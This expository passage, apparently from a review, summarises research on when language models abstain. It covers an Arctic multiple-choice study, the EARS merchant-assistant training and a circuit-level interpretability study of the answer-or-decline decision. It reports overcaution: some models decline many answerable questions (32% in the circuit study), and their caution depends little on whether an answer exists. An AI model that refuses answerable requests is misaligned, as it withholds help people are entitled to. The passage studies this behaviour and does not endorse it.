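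*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with another wrong one. With the correct option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Abstention therefore depended much more on a model's general caution than on whether a correct option was available.

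When a request lacks information, a model can help more by saying what is missing than by simply declining. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained parts of Shopify's assistant for merchants, built on Qwen3-32B, to give a reason, such as missing input, when they could not handle a request. The share of requests handled correctly, including justified abstentions, rose from 68.5% to 78.9%.

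### What decides inside the model

The known-entity signal in Gemma and Claude responds to familiar names. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked more generally for the parts of a model that affect whether it answers or declines. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions.

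Before writing its first token, a model scores every possible token. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a token that begins an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", from the highest score for any other token. They predicted that the model would answer if the difference was positive and abstain otherwise. These predictions were correct 97.6% of the time. The difference was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

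To find the responsible components, they attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to raise the difference on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training, first with pressure to open every gate and then with pressure to close every gate. They treated a component as responsible if its gate resisted the pressure. The resulting circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

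Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. The later components often fail to reverse the preference for answering that has already built up. Strengthening them up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold increase did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

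Training a classifier on the circuit worked better than strengthening parts of it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components to decide when the model should abstain. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the models' own preference, and cut the share of answerable questions that were declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar classifier that used randomly chosen components outside the circuit was right on only about 69% of questions. On two new question sets, the circuit-based classifier outperformed the models' own preference by an average of 6.9 points, so part of the benefit carried over.

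The 12.7% may include warranted abstentions, because a model may not know the answer to an answerable question. The classifier would not necessarily stop a model from naming Sydney as Australia's capital, because that question is answerable even if the model doesn't know the answer. The circuit study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions.
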